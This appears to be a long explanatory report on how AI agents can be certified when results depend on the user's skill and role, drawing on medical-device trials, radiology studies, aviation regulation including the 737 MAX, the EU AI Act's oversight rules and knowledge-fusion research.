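A test of this size can find faults in a design, but it is weak evidence for a claim meant to hold whoever the user is. Even if all 15 participants succeed, as many as 18% of users could still fail, because at that failure rate 15 participants in a row would succeed about one time in twenty. The 2016 edition is consistent with this limited purpose. It says the probability of a use error is very difficult to determine and advises manufacturers to judge such errors mainly by how much harm they could do.

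Caption Health also ran a test with five user groups: hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, registered nurses, medical residents, and medical assistants. Everyone passed the critical tasks. The FDA's summary reports no significant differences between the groups and concludes that people from all these backgrounds performed consistently when given the same training.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. To pass, a participant only had to get the software to save one of the ten views automatically. The nurses also had five to six hours of instruction and practice, while everyone else had an hour and a half. The summary doesn't give the number of participants, and a small test can easily miss a real difference. The participants scanned a model, whereas the nurses in the main trial scanned patients.

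The main trial has a related weakness because it includes 240 examinations but only eight nurses, so it provides much more information about patients than about nurses. A difficulty that affects one nurse in ten had only a 57% chance of affecting any of the eight. The worst result, for the vena cava, has a 95% confidence interval of 41.5% to 73.5%, about two and a half times as wide as it would be if the 240 examinations were independent. This suggests that success probably depended on which nurse held the probe or which cardiologist judged the images.

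A manufacturer doesn't always have to repeat its user tests after changing a device. *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the FDA issued separate guidance in May 2026 on what to include in an application. If a change affects a critical task but the existing safeguards still work, the manufacturer can consider submitting a reasoned argument backed by objective evidence instead of a new test.

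### Clinicians and patients

For some software, the user's identity determines whether the FDA has to see any evidence. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports medical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information of the kind found in patient records or clinical guidelines. It must support a health care professional. And the professional must be able to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

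Suppose a program reads a patient's record, suggests drugs for high blood pressure and cites the guideline behind each suggestion. It may fall outside the FDA's authority if the developer offers it only to doctors, but it fails the third condition and loses this exemption if the developer offers it to patients, even though its suggestions are just as accurate. The FDA kept this distinction when it revised its guidance on decision-support software in January 2026, but the agency became more lenient towards software that recommends a single option. It does not intend to enforce device requirements for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

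Caption Guidance can't use this exemption whoever the user is, because it analyses images.

The argument for treating doctors and patients differently is that a doctor can catch a bad recommendation and a patient often can't. This is plausible, but the law treats all doctors as able to do so without requiring a test. A doctor may read the reasons for a recommendation and still misjudge it. In Campagner and colleagues' data, many clinicians misjudged when to overrule the AI.

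### Whether experience predicts who benefits

Testing by group makes sense only if the groups perform differently with the agent. Nurses and sonographers clearly do, but it is less clear whether similar labels are useful among people who can all do the task already.

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, examined this with 140 radiologists and 324 chest X-ray cases. The radiologists estimated the probability of each of 15 findings, with and without predictions from an AI. Each radiologist's error is the average distance between these estimates and the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. The benefit of the AI is the error without it minus the error with it.

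Radiologists differed a great deal in how much they benefited from AI assistance. Error fell by 0.47 points among the half who benefited most and rose by 0.36 among the rest. Both changes are modest compared with unassisted errors of roughly 6 to 14 points, but they nearly cancel out, so the average benefit was close to zero.

The researchers then tried to predict which radiologists would benefit, using three facts a hospital could easily look up: whether the radiologist had more than six years of experience, specialised in chest imaging, or had used AI tools before. A model that combined all three failed to predict who would benefit more. The radiologists predicted to benefit more improved by 0.070 points, and those predicted to benefit less improved by 0.091.

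Skill at the task didn't reliably predict the benefit either. A simpler analysis would have suggested that it did, because chance alone can produce a link between low skill and high benefit. For example, two radiologists might each have a usual error of 10 points, which the AI doesn't change. On the unassisted cases, the first has an error of 12 through bad luck, and the second has an error of 8 through good luck. With the AI, both can be expected to have an error of 10. The first radiologist then seems to be less skilled and to have improved by 2 points with the AI, while the second seems to be more skilled and to have got worse by 2.

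Yu and colleagues avoided this by measuring skill on one set of cases and benefit on another. When they used the same cases for both, each extra point of unassisted error appeared to add about 0.36 points of benefit. With separate cases, the link was no longer statistically significant. An assessor who wants to claim that an agent helps weaker users most should check for this error first.

Experience may still matter. The confidence interval for each predicted group extends about 0.3 points either way, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. All its participants were radiologists, so it didn't test the widest differences in expertise.

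*Deep learning based automatic detection algorithm for acute intracranial haemorrhage* covers a wider range. In this trial, doctors looked for bleeding inside the skull on brain scans, and the gain in accuracy from the AI was smallest for the most specialised group:

| Readers | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors outside radiology | 91.89% | 95.05% | 3.15 | 39% |
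| Radiologists | 94.59% | 97.41% | 2.82 | 52% |
| Neuroradiologists | 97.64% | 98.65% | 1.01 (not significant) | 43% |

The last column, calculated from the others, shows that the AI removed between two-fifths and half of each group's errors. The neuroradiologists gained the fewest points largely because they had the fewest errors to remove. The confidence intervals for the three gains also overlap. *The virtual reference radiologist* likewise reports the largest increases in correct diagnoses among radiologists with little experience, but the overall improvement in that study, from 75.4% to 78.3%, was not statistically significant.

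These results suggest that an assessor can use a user's category to estimate roughly how accurate the team will be, but can learn much less from it about how much the AI will help a particular person in that category. The category matters to a hospital that requires 96% accuracy on brain scans because, on these figures, radiologists with the AI reach that level and doctors outside radiology do not. But years of experience are a poor guide to which of the hospital's radiologists will do worse with an AI than without it. The ten late couriers were easy to exclude because they shared an obvious trait, but Yu and colleagues found no such trait among the radiologists whom the AI made worse.

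The AI's accuracy did affect the benefit. Radiologists gained more when the AI's prediction was close to the truth, and they performed worse when it was inaccurate. This is a reason to keep testing the AI carefully even when the certificate covers the team.

The kind of people who take part in a study can also matter. In an exploratory comparison, Vaccaro and colleagues found that crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks) tended to benefit less from AI than other participants, so results from crowdworkers may not apply to professionals.

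### Pairing users and agents by personality

Personality might explain more than job titles and years of experience, which explain little. Ju and Aral (2025) tested this in *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*. They measured five standard traits in 1,258 people: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each person then spent 40 minutes making advertisements for a think tank with an AI agent that could chat, edit the text and choose or generate images. The researchers randomly instructed each agent to behave as if it were high or low on each trait. Another 1,168 people rated the 7,266 advertisements.

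Some pairings did worse than the two partners' separate traits would predict. The largest effect was for extraverted people with a conscientious agent, whose advertisements scored 0.39 standard deviations lower. Conscientious people with an agreeable agent scored 0.29 lower, and neurotic people with a conscientious agent scored 0.26 lower. However, conscientious people wrote better text with a conscientious agent, and extraverted people with an extraverted one.

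The same instruction to be conscientious was therefore associated with better text from some users and worse text from others. This is a harder problem for a certifier than a difference in skill. If users differ only in skill, two agents will rank in the same order for everyone. But if the effect of an agent's behaviour depends on the user, the better agent may differ from user to user, and a ranking based on the average user will be wrong for some of them.

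The paper's title is more optimistic than the experiment supports. The three largest effects were losses, and the benefit of deliberate matching is an inference, because Ju and Aral did not compare a group given well-matched agents with a group given standard ones. None of the individual pairings had a reliable effect on how participants rated the teamwork, so a certifier could not find the bad pairings by asking users how well they had worked with the agent. The experiment also took place in October 2024 and covered only one creative task, so the same pairings may not fail in an operating theatre.

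Personality would also be an awkward basis for a certificate. A hospital can check whether someone is a registered nurse, but it would have to survey its staff to learn who is extraverted. A certifier could instead keep the agent's manner constant and test the agent with people of varied personalities, or require the agent to work acceptably across that range.

### Users who might do harm

Safety assessments of general-purpose AI models divide users by skill as well, but for the opposite purpose. The developer wants to show that the model does not give much help to people who would use it to make biological or chemical weapons. If $V(a,u,r)$ is what user $u$ achieves with the model and $V_0(u)$ is what the same person achieves without it, the quantity of interest is the difference

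$$V(a,u,r) - V_0(u),$$

which the field calls uplift. A standard for safety then sets a maximum for this difference, where an ordinary certificate sets a minimum for $V$. The developer also has less control over $U$. Caption Health can put the required training on the label, but someone who wants to build a weapon will ignore a label that excludes them.

Developers have set separate thresholds for different kinds of user. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI classed a model's biological and chemical capability as "High" if the model could meaningfully help novices (people with a basic relevant technical background) create a known threat. The next level, "Critical", included enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy similarly had one threshold for people with a basic technical background, such as an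 undergraduate science degree, and a higher one for state programmes with moderate resources and their own experts.

Novices and experts require different tests because they need different kinds of help, so a model could pass a test with one group and fail with the other. A novice may need a patient explanation of a standard laboratory technique. An expert already knows the technique but might gain a lot from a new idea or faster analysis.

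In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues had 153 people with little laboratory experience attempt a series of biology tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial ran from June to August 2025. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. In the language-model group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference well within chance.

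These percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other, so the comparison has little power to detect uplift. Most of these novices failed whether or not they had a language model, just as the sonographers' images were good with or without the software. In both cases, the agent could have had an effect that the main result didn't show.

The separate tasks are more informative. The group with language models succeeded more often in four of the five, and the largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3% of the other group. None of these differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

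The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on novices of this kind. It doesn't rule out a moderate effect, and its result may not apply to later models or to trained biologists. The participants also did the laboratory work themselves and used the models as advisers, so the result doesn't cover users who hand whole steps to an agent.

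## How does the evidence change with the user's role?

The same biologist, with the same training, may ask a model for advice or let an agent carry out whole steps. This difference in role can change what a certifier has to find out about the agent.

Suppose the delivery firm replaces its navigation device with an agent that can also steer the van, rearrange the round and rebook deliveries through a courier's account. The firm can give Maria, one of its couriers, at least five jobs with the same agent. Across these jobs, only $r$ changes in $V(a,u,r)$.

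| Maria's role | What she must be able to do | What must be shown about the agent | A test that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator: she drives and the agent suggests routes | Understand a suggestion in time and reject a bad one | Its suggestions are accurate and clear to someone who is driving | Couriers drive real rounds, on which a few suggestions are wrong |
| Supervisor: the agent drives and she watches the road | Stay alert, notice an error and stop it | Its errors are visible early enough, and the override always works | Long drives with a few planted errors |
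| Takes over on failure: the agent drives and she sorts parcels until it alerts her | Drop what she is doing, grasp the situation and drive | It detects its own limits and warns her early enough | Surprise takeovers, with every alarm that the real failure would set off |
| Equal partner: they plan the round together | Give her reasons, follow the agent's and settle disagreements | It uses her information and reports changes to its plan | Planning tasks in which each has information that the other lacks |
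| Delegator: the agent rebooks missed deliveries after she has gone home | State what she wants, set limits and check the results | It stays within the limits, asks when an instruction is unclear and stops when she withdraws permission | Vague instructions and withdrawn permissions, with results compared to what couriers wanted |

Good results with a user in one role are weak evidence for another role. Maria may be an excellent driver who quickly rejects a bad route, but still lose concentration after watching the agent drive well for two hours.

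The supervisor's role is also hard to test because a good agent rarely makes errors for the supervisor to catch. If the agent makes one dangerous error per 1,000 hours, a 40-hour test has only about a 4% chance of including one, so testers have to plant errors. But if they plant one every hour, Maria will probably be more watchful than in her real job, where an error occurs about twice a year, and the test will overstate how many she would catch on the job.

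### Europe's levels for aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024) classifies aviation AI by the user's role. The levels depend on who decides, who acts and how closely the user oversees the system. The last column of this table is inferred from those definitions and is not EASA's own list of objectives.

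| Level | Who decides and acts | Evidence it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation, and 1B, assistance with decisions | The user decides and carries out every action | Users understand the output in time and decide well with it |
| 2A, cooperation | The system can decide and act under the user's direction | Users notice when to step in, and the override works at any moment |
| 2B, collaboration | As in 2A, but in pursuit of a shared goal | User and system have the same picture of the situation and can reassign tasks without leaving gaps |
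| 3A, safeguarded automation | The system decides and acts while a person monitors it remotely | The remote person receives enough information, early enough, to intervene |
| 3B, unsupervised automation | The system decides and acts alone | The system copes with failures that a user would otherwise have handled |

In cooperation, the system helps the user reach the user's own goal, and the division of tasks is fixed in advance. In collaboration, the user and system work out a solution together and can redistribute tasks, so communication between them matters much more. EASA's wider plan for AI also has a Level 0, for systems that process information without a direct user or any link to a decision.

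The need for evidence about users is greatest at the middle levels, where the system acts and a person has to correct it. At Level 3B, the evidence about the agent has to be much stronger, but there is no user to test during the operation.

EASA distinguishes the explanations that pilots and air traffic controllers need from those that developers, certifying authorities and accident investigators need outside the operation. An engineer may want to know in detail how a model arrived at its output, while a pilot wants only what bears on the next action, in time to act on it. Showing that an explanation satisfies an engineer therefore doesn't show that a pilot can use it.

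A thorough check by the user can reduce the evidence needed about the agent. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) writes that a tool may need no qualification of its own if its outputs are fully and independently verified. If people rely on the output in a safety-related task without that check, the tool needs qualification to a standard that matches the risk.

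These levels and the specifications based on them are not yet binding. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a formal proposal with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. It covers Levels 1 and 2 and was open for comment for three months, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. EASA's September paper lists the agency's recent work but mentions neither a second proposal nor a final decision on the first.

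Guidance for Level 3 is at an earlier stage. In June 2026, EASA released a draft third issue of its concept paper. The draft extends the guidance to operations where the user is remote or absent, and EASA took comments on it until 12 August.

### The 737 MAX and the pilot as safeguard

In its September paper, EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the role expected of the human is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. The Boeing 737 MAX shows why they should ask this.

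The aircraft's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) used conventional software, not machine learning, but its certification depended on what a user would do when it went wrong. MCAS operated while the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. If either of two sensors indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS acted again five seconds later if the reading was still too high.

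In October 2018 and March 2019, two of these aircraft crashed after false sensor readings activated MCAS, killing all 346 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined how the design had passed certification. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists four assumptions that Boeing had made about pilots:

- They would readily recognise an unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
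- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the control column.
- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised in training.

Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed these assumptions, and Boeing relied on them to class an unwanted activation of MCAS as "major", the second-lowest of four hazard classes. That class determined how strict the requirements were for the systems behind MCAS.

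Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by making the stabiliser move, without simulating a cause. The pilots felt heavier controls and could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping. In real flight, a false sensor reading also set off warnings that the tests left out: the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

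Three crews faced the real combination, and each responded differently. The first flew the Lion Air aircraft on the flight before its crash. After several nose-down movements, the captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim, which moves the stabiliser. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he disconnected it again. The crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight and landed.

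The next crew flew the same aircraft with the same sensor error of about 20 degrees. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew countered each movement, though the last few only partly.

In the second accident, the Ethiopian Airlines crew discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data suggest they used them. But the stabiliser's position was still forcing the nose down, and the switches had disconnected the pilots' electric trim as well as the automatic trim. The data show that the pilots made two brief trim inputs about half a minute before impact, which suggests they had restored the electric trim. Five seconds later, the stabiliser automatically moved nose-down again.

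The NTSB criticized the certification process for relying on pilots to respond correctly without examining how several simultaneous alerts might affect their response. It left judgment of the pilots' actions to the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigations. The two Lion Air flights also show that evidence about a role can't be separated from evidence about users, since the results differed even though the aircraft, the fault and the pilots' task were the same.

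The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to have Boeing reassess the 737 MAX, taking into account every alert that could accompany a failure, and to have other manufacturers do the same wherever they had assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly. It also asked the FAA to alert regulators abroad, develop methods for validating assumptions about pilots, and write those methods into its rules. The last two recommendations were to set design standards for systems that show pilots which action to take first, and then to require their installation.

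The problem dates back to at least 2002, when a study by the FAA and industry, cited by the NTSB, found no available method for evaluating the probability of human error with a particular design. Without such a method, a manufacturer can easily assume that the desired response is likely.

An assumption of this kind could also decide whether a regulator accepts an AI agent at all. Aviation assigns assurance levels by how severe a failure would be, and "catastrophic" and "hazardous" failures normally require levels A and B. EASA's 2024 concept paper excludes supervised machine learning from those two levels for now. The agency would consider it at level C, which normally applies when a failure is only "major". Overestimating how well the pilot would respond could therefore lower a failure's rating to "major" and make the agent eligible.

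### Which user of the drone?

A certifier may also have to choose among several simultaneous users with different roles. Blasch and colleagues describe a drone whose pilot sits at a console on the ground. An air traffic controller deals with the pilot and with other machines, which supply weather, navigation and airspace information. Blasch and colleagues ask what is being certified here but spell out only one possibility, certifying the person at the console.

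Suppose the agent detects aircraft near a drone and proposes a change of course. The drone's pilot is an operator, so the evidence must show that pilots understand the proposal and act on it before the aircraft come too close. The air traffic controller doesn't fly the drone but has to keep it apart from other traffic, so a tester would measure whether the drone and its pilot carry out the controller's instructions on time, and whether the agent ever causes a turn that the controller didn't expect.

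Another machine may use the agent's detections to plan a different drone's route. If an aircraft disappears from the detections, that machine can't tell whether the aircraft has left the area or the camera has failed, unless the designers have given the agent a way to report the difference. Tests for a machine user should include delayed, missing and contradictory data.

An agent could meet one of these needs and fail the others. A sudden swerve may be what the console pilot wants, even though it upsets the controller's plan for three other aircraft. If a certificate for the drone's agent doesn't name the role, the controller may assume it covers situations that were tested only for the pilot's role.

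### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes one role, the overseer's, a legal requirement. Article 14 applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand the system's capabilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally
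- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- intervene or stop the system safely

When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other biometric features, two competent people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

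Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. A provider could point to a clear display and a working stop button, but the 737 MAX also had working cutout switches. The crews struggled to recognise, among several alarms, that they should set the switches to cutout and leave them there. A convincing demonstration of human oversight would therefore measure how often overseers stop the system when they should and how often they stop it needlessly.

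High-risk systems in areas such as employment were originally due to meet these requirements from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for those systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

In aviation, the requirements apply mainly through sector rules. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation, and EASA wrote its 2025 proposal in response to the part of the Act that contains Article 14.

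### Agents that act with a user's account

An overseer is present while the system works, but a delegator may not check the work until it is finished. For agents that log in as their users, *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes a certificate that covers the limits of the agent's authority as much as its skill.

They define a delegation right as an account holder's authority to let an automated proxy use privileges that the holder already has. The holder can revoke the right at any time, and the agent acts in the holder's name and can't do more than the holder could. If Maria may rebook a delivery but not issue a refund, then neither may her agent. The proposed certificate has six dimensions:

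| Dimension | What the agent or its provider must do | Does the test need a user? |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Use only the data that the task needs, and delete it when the user revokes access | Mostly not |
| System load | Respect limits on the number and speed of requests | No |
| Authorisation and identity | Check that the user gave explicit permission, and stay within the user's rights | Yes, to show that users understood what they permitted |
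| Logging | Keep reliable records of permissions, actions and confirmations | Only to show that users can follow the records |
| Security | Detect attacks and leaks, suspend the agent and report what happened | Mostly not |
| Accountability | Accept responsibility for actions outside the permitted scope | No |

The last column, which is not part of their proposal, shows that testers could check much of this certificate using scripted accounts and no human participants. This is unusual for a role that depends so much on what the user wants.

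Zhang and Xu would certify each task separately. Permission to compare products should not include permission to pay for one, and permission to summarise messages should not include permission to send them. Actions that are hard to undo, such as transferring money or deleting important data, would need further confirmation from the user. When the user revokes access, the agent's credentials should stop working and pending actions should halt.

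This certificate would also change who controls access. At present, a platform such as an online shop can block an agent just because it is automated. Under the proposal, it could no longer refuse a certified agent for that reason, though it could still suspend one for documented violations. Zhang and Xu note that platforms know their own systems best but have a motive to exclude rivals' agents. Where this conflict of interest is serious, they favour independent certifiers under public oversight.

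The argument rests on an economic model and illustrative simulations, not on tests of real agents, and Zhang and Xu say the model doesn't identify one set of certification rules as best. The six dimensions also leave out much of what a delegator cares about. Maria's agent could respect every limit, keep perfect records and still rebook a parcel for a morning when the customer is always at work. A tester would have to ask couriers what they had wanted and compare it with what the agent did to find such mistakes. The tester would also need to check whether users read confirmation requests, because a user who approves 50 a day may stop reading them.

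### Roles that change during operation

An agent may also change its user's role during a task. Blasch and colleagues suggest that an autonomous car's AI could switch itself off and return control to the driver when fog makes its camera images too noisy. This keeps the AI within the conditions it was designed for, but the driver has to take over at a difficult moment.

An invented example shows what a certifier could miss. Suppose that one trip in 100 runs into fog. The agent causes an accident on one clear trip in 10,000 and would cause one on one foggy trip in 100. Let $q$ be the chance of an accident when the agent hands a foggy trip to the driver. The expected number of accidents per 10,000 trips is then

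$$0.99 + 100q.$$

| What happens in fog | Accidents per 10,000 trips |
|---|---|
| The agent keeps driving | 1.99 |
| It hands over, and $q$ is 0.5% | 1.49 |
| It hands over, and $q$ is 1% | 1.99 |
| It hands over, and $q$ is 3% | 3.99 |

With the handover, the agent's own record improves from 1.99 accidents per 10,000 trips to 1, because it no longer includes the foggy trips. But if $q$ is 3%, the total number of accidents doubles. The handover makes the car safer only if the driver has fewer accidents on the foggy trips than the agent would have had.

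Measuring $q$ requires a handover test, because neither a test of the agent in clear weather nor an ordinary driving test measures it. A driver who looks up from a parcel doesn't know where the other cars are, as they would after ten minutes of steering through the fog. The test therefore has to vary what the driver was doing beforehand, how much warning the agent gives and what the driver can see on taking control. Reaction time alone is a poor measure, since a driver can grab the wheel within a second and then steer the wrong way.

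The test must also be large. To show with 95% confidence that $q$ is below 1%, a tester needs 299 takeovers in a row without an accident. Fifteen participants with one takeover each would be far too few. A formal model of how drivers respond can reduce the number of trials needed, but someone then has to validate the model.

Control also has to pass back to the agent. On the 737 MAX, pilots could not restore their electric trim without also restoring the automatic trim. A handover test should therefore include the return to automation and check whether the user knows afterwards which functions the machine controls.

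Some role changes happen gradually. If Maria supervises the agent for three months without seeing an error, she may start sorting parcels while it drives. Her role has then changed from supervising the agent to taking over when it fails, but the firm's evidence covers only supervision.

Research offers little help with such gradual changes. In *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 studies with human participants, published between 2007 and 2024. They argue that roles in a team develop over time, but found that most of the research covered assigning roles and coordinating work, and far less of it covered how teams adapt in the long run. Until there is better evidence, the firm would have to check periodically whether Maria is still watching the road.

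## Can a shared interface or a scorecard separate the machine from its user?

Checking every user in every role takes a lot of work, so a certifier will want to settle as much as possible about the agent before involving any users. Two proposals from research on information fusion, the combination of data from several sources, might help. Human-agent knowledge fusion gives people and machine agents a shared workspace to exchange information. The Multisource AI Scorecard Table is a checklist for rating an AI system. Blasch and colleagues recommend the scorecard as a step towards certification, and they were considering knowledge fusion when they suggested certifying an agent independently of the type of user.

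### Explaining and telling

*Towards human-agent knowledge fusion (HAKF) in support of distributed coalition teams* (Braines, Cerutti and colleagues, 2020) is about military coalitions, where people have to work at short notice with unfamiliar machine agents. There is rarely time to retrain a model for a new situation, so users have to adapt general-purpose models themselves. They do this in Cogni-sketch, a program that displays shared information as a graph, with cameras, events and reports as nodes and the relationships between them as links. People and machine agents can both read the graph and add to it.

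Explainability usually carries information from the machine to the human, as when an agent explains a conclusion by highlighting the parts of a video and its soundtrack that influenced it most. Tellability usually carries information the other way, when a person gives the agent local knowledge it lacks. Braines and colleagues expect explanations to increase people's confidence and telling to improve the machine's performance, and they hope the two together will lead to better decisions.

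The main example is a camera in a nightclub. A user drags the camera's feed onto the screen and drops an activity-recognition service onto it. The service's developers trained its neural network on UCF-101, a general collection of videos covering 101 human activities. On this feed, the service frequently reports "shotput" and "hammer throw", presumably because it can only choose among those 101 labels and some dancers look a little like athletes. The user marks both labels as regular for this camera, and services that receive its output then ignore them.

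In a second example, the user defines a bomb attack as a combination of simpler events that microphones can detect, such as an explosion and a siren, occurring within a limited time and area. Cogni-sketch turns this definition into logical rules that machine agents can apply immediately.

The user in both examples is a system designer, who configures the system for somebody else. The person who later watches for threats and decides what to do is the decision-maker. *Human-Agent Knowledge Fusion* (Braines, 2024), a doctoral thesis, extends the list to seven roles, including the machine agents, the people affected by a decision and the examiners who audit the system. So a certifier can correctly identify at least two users of the nightclub service, the designer and the decision-maker, and they need different things from it.

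### An argument for certifying the agent alone

The 2020 paper doesn't discuss certification. The reasoning behind the suggestion by Blasch and colleagues might go like this:

1. Everything that passes between the agent and its users goes through the graph.
2. The graph has defined types of nodes and links, so a tester can specify what the agent may receive and what it must return.
3. The agent knows nothing else about its users, so two users who enter the same information get the same output.
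4. If the agent responds acceptably to everything that users may enter, its output is acceptable whoever the user is.

This is a sensible way to test software, and a certifier who could complete it would have a much stronger claim about the component than one based on a few typical inputs. But the claim would still cover only the component, because two decision-makers can receive the same alert from the nightclub, and one may send a guard while the other assumes it is another dancer.

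The first two steps also fail for Cogni-sketch as its developers describe it. Any person or machine agent can add new types of item at any time, and users can create concepts and relationships without naming them, so a tester can't list everything that an agent may receive. Information can also bypass the graph, because Braines allows machine agents to communicate directly with each other and people to talk outside the system. The argument works only for a closed workspace, but Braines wanted a flexible one for situations that nobody had predicted.

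### What the nightclub filter does to a certificate

Tellability causes a more serious problem, because it lets users change what the certifier tested. Suppose that 20 fights a month take place in front of the nightclub camera. The service labels 12 of them "punching" and six "hammer throw", and it misses the other two. It also labels dancers "hammer throw" 900 times and "punching" 30 times. The decision-maker gets an alert for either label unless the designer has told the system to ignore it. (All these figures are invented.)

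| Per month | Designer ignores neither label | Designer ignores "hammer throw" |
|---|---|---|
| Fights that cause an alert | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| False alerts | 930 | 30 |

Neither designer has made an obvious mistake. The first leaves the decision-maker with about 30 false alerts a night, who may soon stop looking at them. The second removes nearly all false alerts but also a third of the real ones. Both systems contain the same neural network, and a certificate stating that the network detects 90% of fights would be true in both cases.

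Explainability is of limited help because a decision-maker can ask why an alert appeared but can't ask about one that the filter removed, unless the display also shows what the designer chose to ignore.

If $a_k$ is agent $a$ in configuration $k$, and $K$ is the set of configurations that designers may choose, the user-independent claim becomes

$$V(a_k,u,r) \ge \tau \quad \text{for every } u \text{ in } U \text{ and every } k \text{ in } K.$$

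A designer who may ignore any combination of the 101 labels has $2^{101}$ possible configurations, or about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$. A tester doesn't have to try them all, because recording which labels the network gives to fights is enough to calculate how many alerts any filter would remove. The tester would know in advance that ignoring "hammer throw" loses six fights, and the certificate could forbid it.

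That calculation is less reliable the more the test footage differs from what the real camera records. Braines and colleagues point out that which labels count as normal may differ between night and day, or between a crowded room and an empty one. A filter designed for one of these conditions may therefore be wrong in another. The calculation also doesn't cover rules that users write themselves, such as the one for a bomb attack, because a tester can't list every rule they might write.

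The thesis goes further and allows machine agents to adjust their behaviour to whatever appears in the graph, without anyone deliberately reconfiguring them. An analyst writing a note for a colleague could then unknowingly change an agent's behaviour. Using the agent would no longer be clearly different from configuring it, and the certifier would have to decide which notes invalidate the certificate.

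### Later work on knowledge fusion

These objections are theoretical, and an experiment could still show that they matter little in practice. Braines and colleagues reported no user evaluation in 2020, but they planned two, one with a large group of online workers doing simple tasks and another with a few experts such as intelligence analysts.

Blasch joined the next stage of the research as a co-author of *Supporting Agile User Fusion Analytics through Human-Agent Knowledge Fusion*, in which Braines, Preece and colleagues (2021) describe two uses of Cogni-sketch: analysing intelligence from public sources and combining the outputs of sensors and machine agents. They write that fusion should take into account the needs of each type of user. That is good design advice, but it suggests that how well the system works depends on the type of user.

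In his thesis, Braines reports two user tests of the Cogni-sketch workspace. In the first, an expert analyst used it on real public data for three months. In the second, twelve inexperienced users did a simulated exercise in which they searched social media posts, answered two intelligence questions and presented their conclusions. They completed the task, which is evidence that novices can use the workspace, but not that a machine agent serves novices and experts equally well, because the expert had a different task and Braines studied the integration of machine agents separately from the novice experiment. He analysed what the participants did at each stage but did not run the further tests that would measure an improvement in performance.

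He also explains why such tests are hard to arrange. If developers can build a custom system in advance, they can test how well people decide with it before deployment. Knowledge fusion is for fast-moving situations in which they can't do that, so it is most useful where there is the least opportunity to certify anything beforehand.

The workspace can give a certifier good records. Braines requires an implementation to record who created or changed each item and when, and to admit only approved machine agents. A certificate could cover one agent in one saved configuration, and an examiner could use the records to check whether the agent in service still has that configuration. The certifier could also restrict who may change the configuration, so that decision-makers can read explanations but only trained designers can add filters.

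The workspace would also make a good test bench. A tester could give 50 people the same agent, configuration and camera feed, and record what each person does with the alerts. This would measure how much the result depends on the user, which a certifier needs to know before claiming the two are independent. The software was still immature when the research alliance behind it published its project page. DAIS's *Cogni-Sketch* puts it at readiness level 3 to 4, on a scale where 9 means proven in operation.

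### Nine criteria from intelligence analysis

The scorecard takes a simpler approach and asks someone to rate the system. A team from US government and industry developed it in 2019 from nine standards that American intelligence agencies use to judge their analysts' reports. Blasch and colleagues also adapt the criteria to software that classifies images:

| Criterion | A good intelligence report | A good image classifier |
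|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Describes the quality and credibility of its sources | Has documented data suitable for training and testing |
| Uncertainty | Expresses and explains how uncertain its judgments are | Comes with figures such as detection and false-alarm rates |
| Distinguishing | Separates evidence from the analyst's assumptions | Separates real images from generated ones, and human labels from machine labels |
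| Analysis of alternatives | Considers other explanations | Shows other plausible identifications |
| Customer relevance | Addresses what matters to the reader | Meets the customer's needs |
| Logical argumentation | Argues clearly | Uses logical rules and statistical reasoning |
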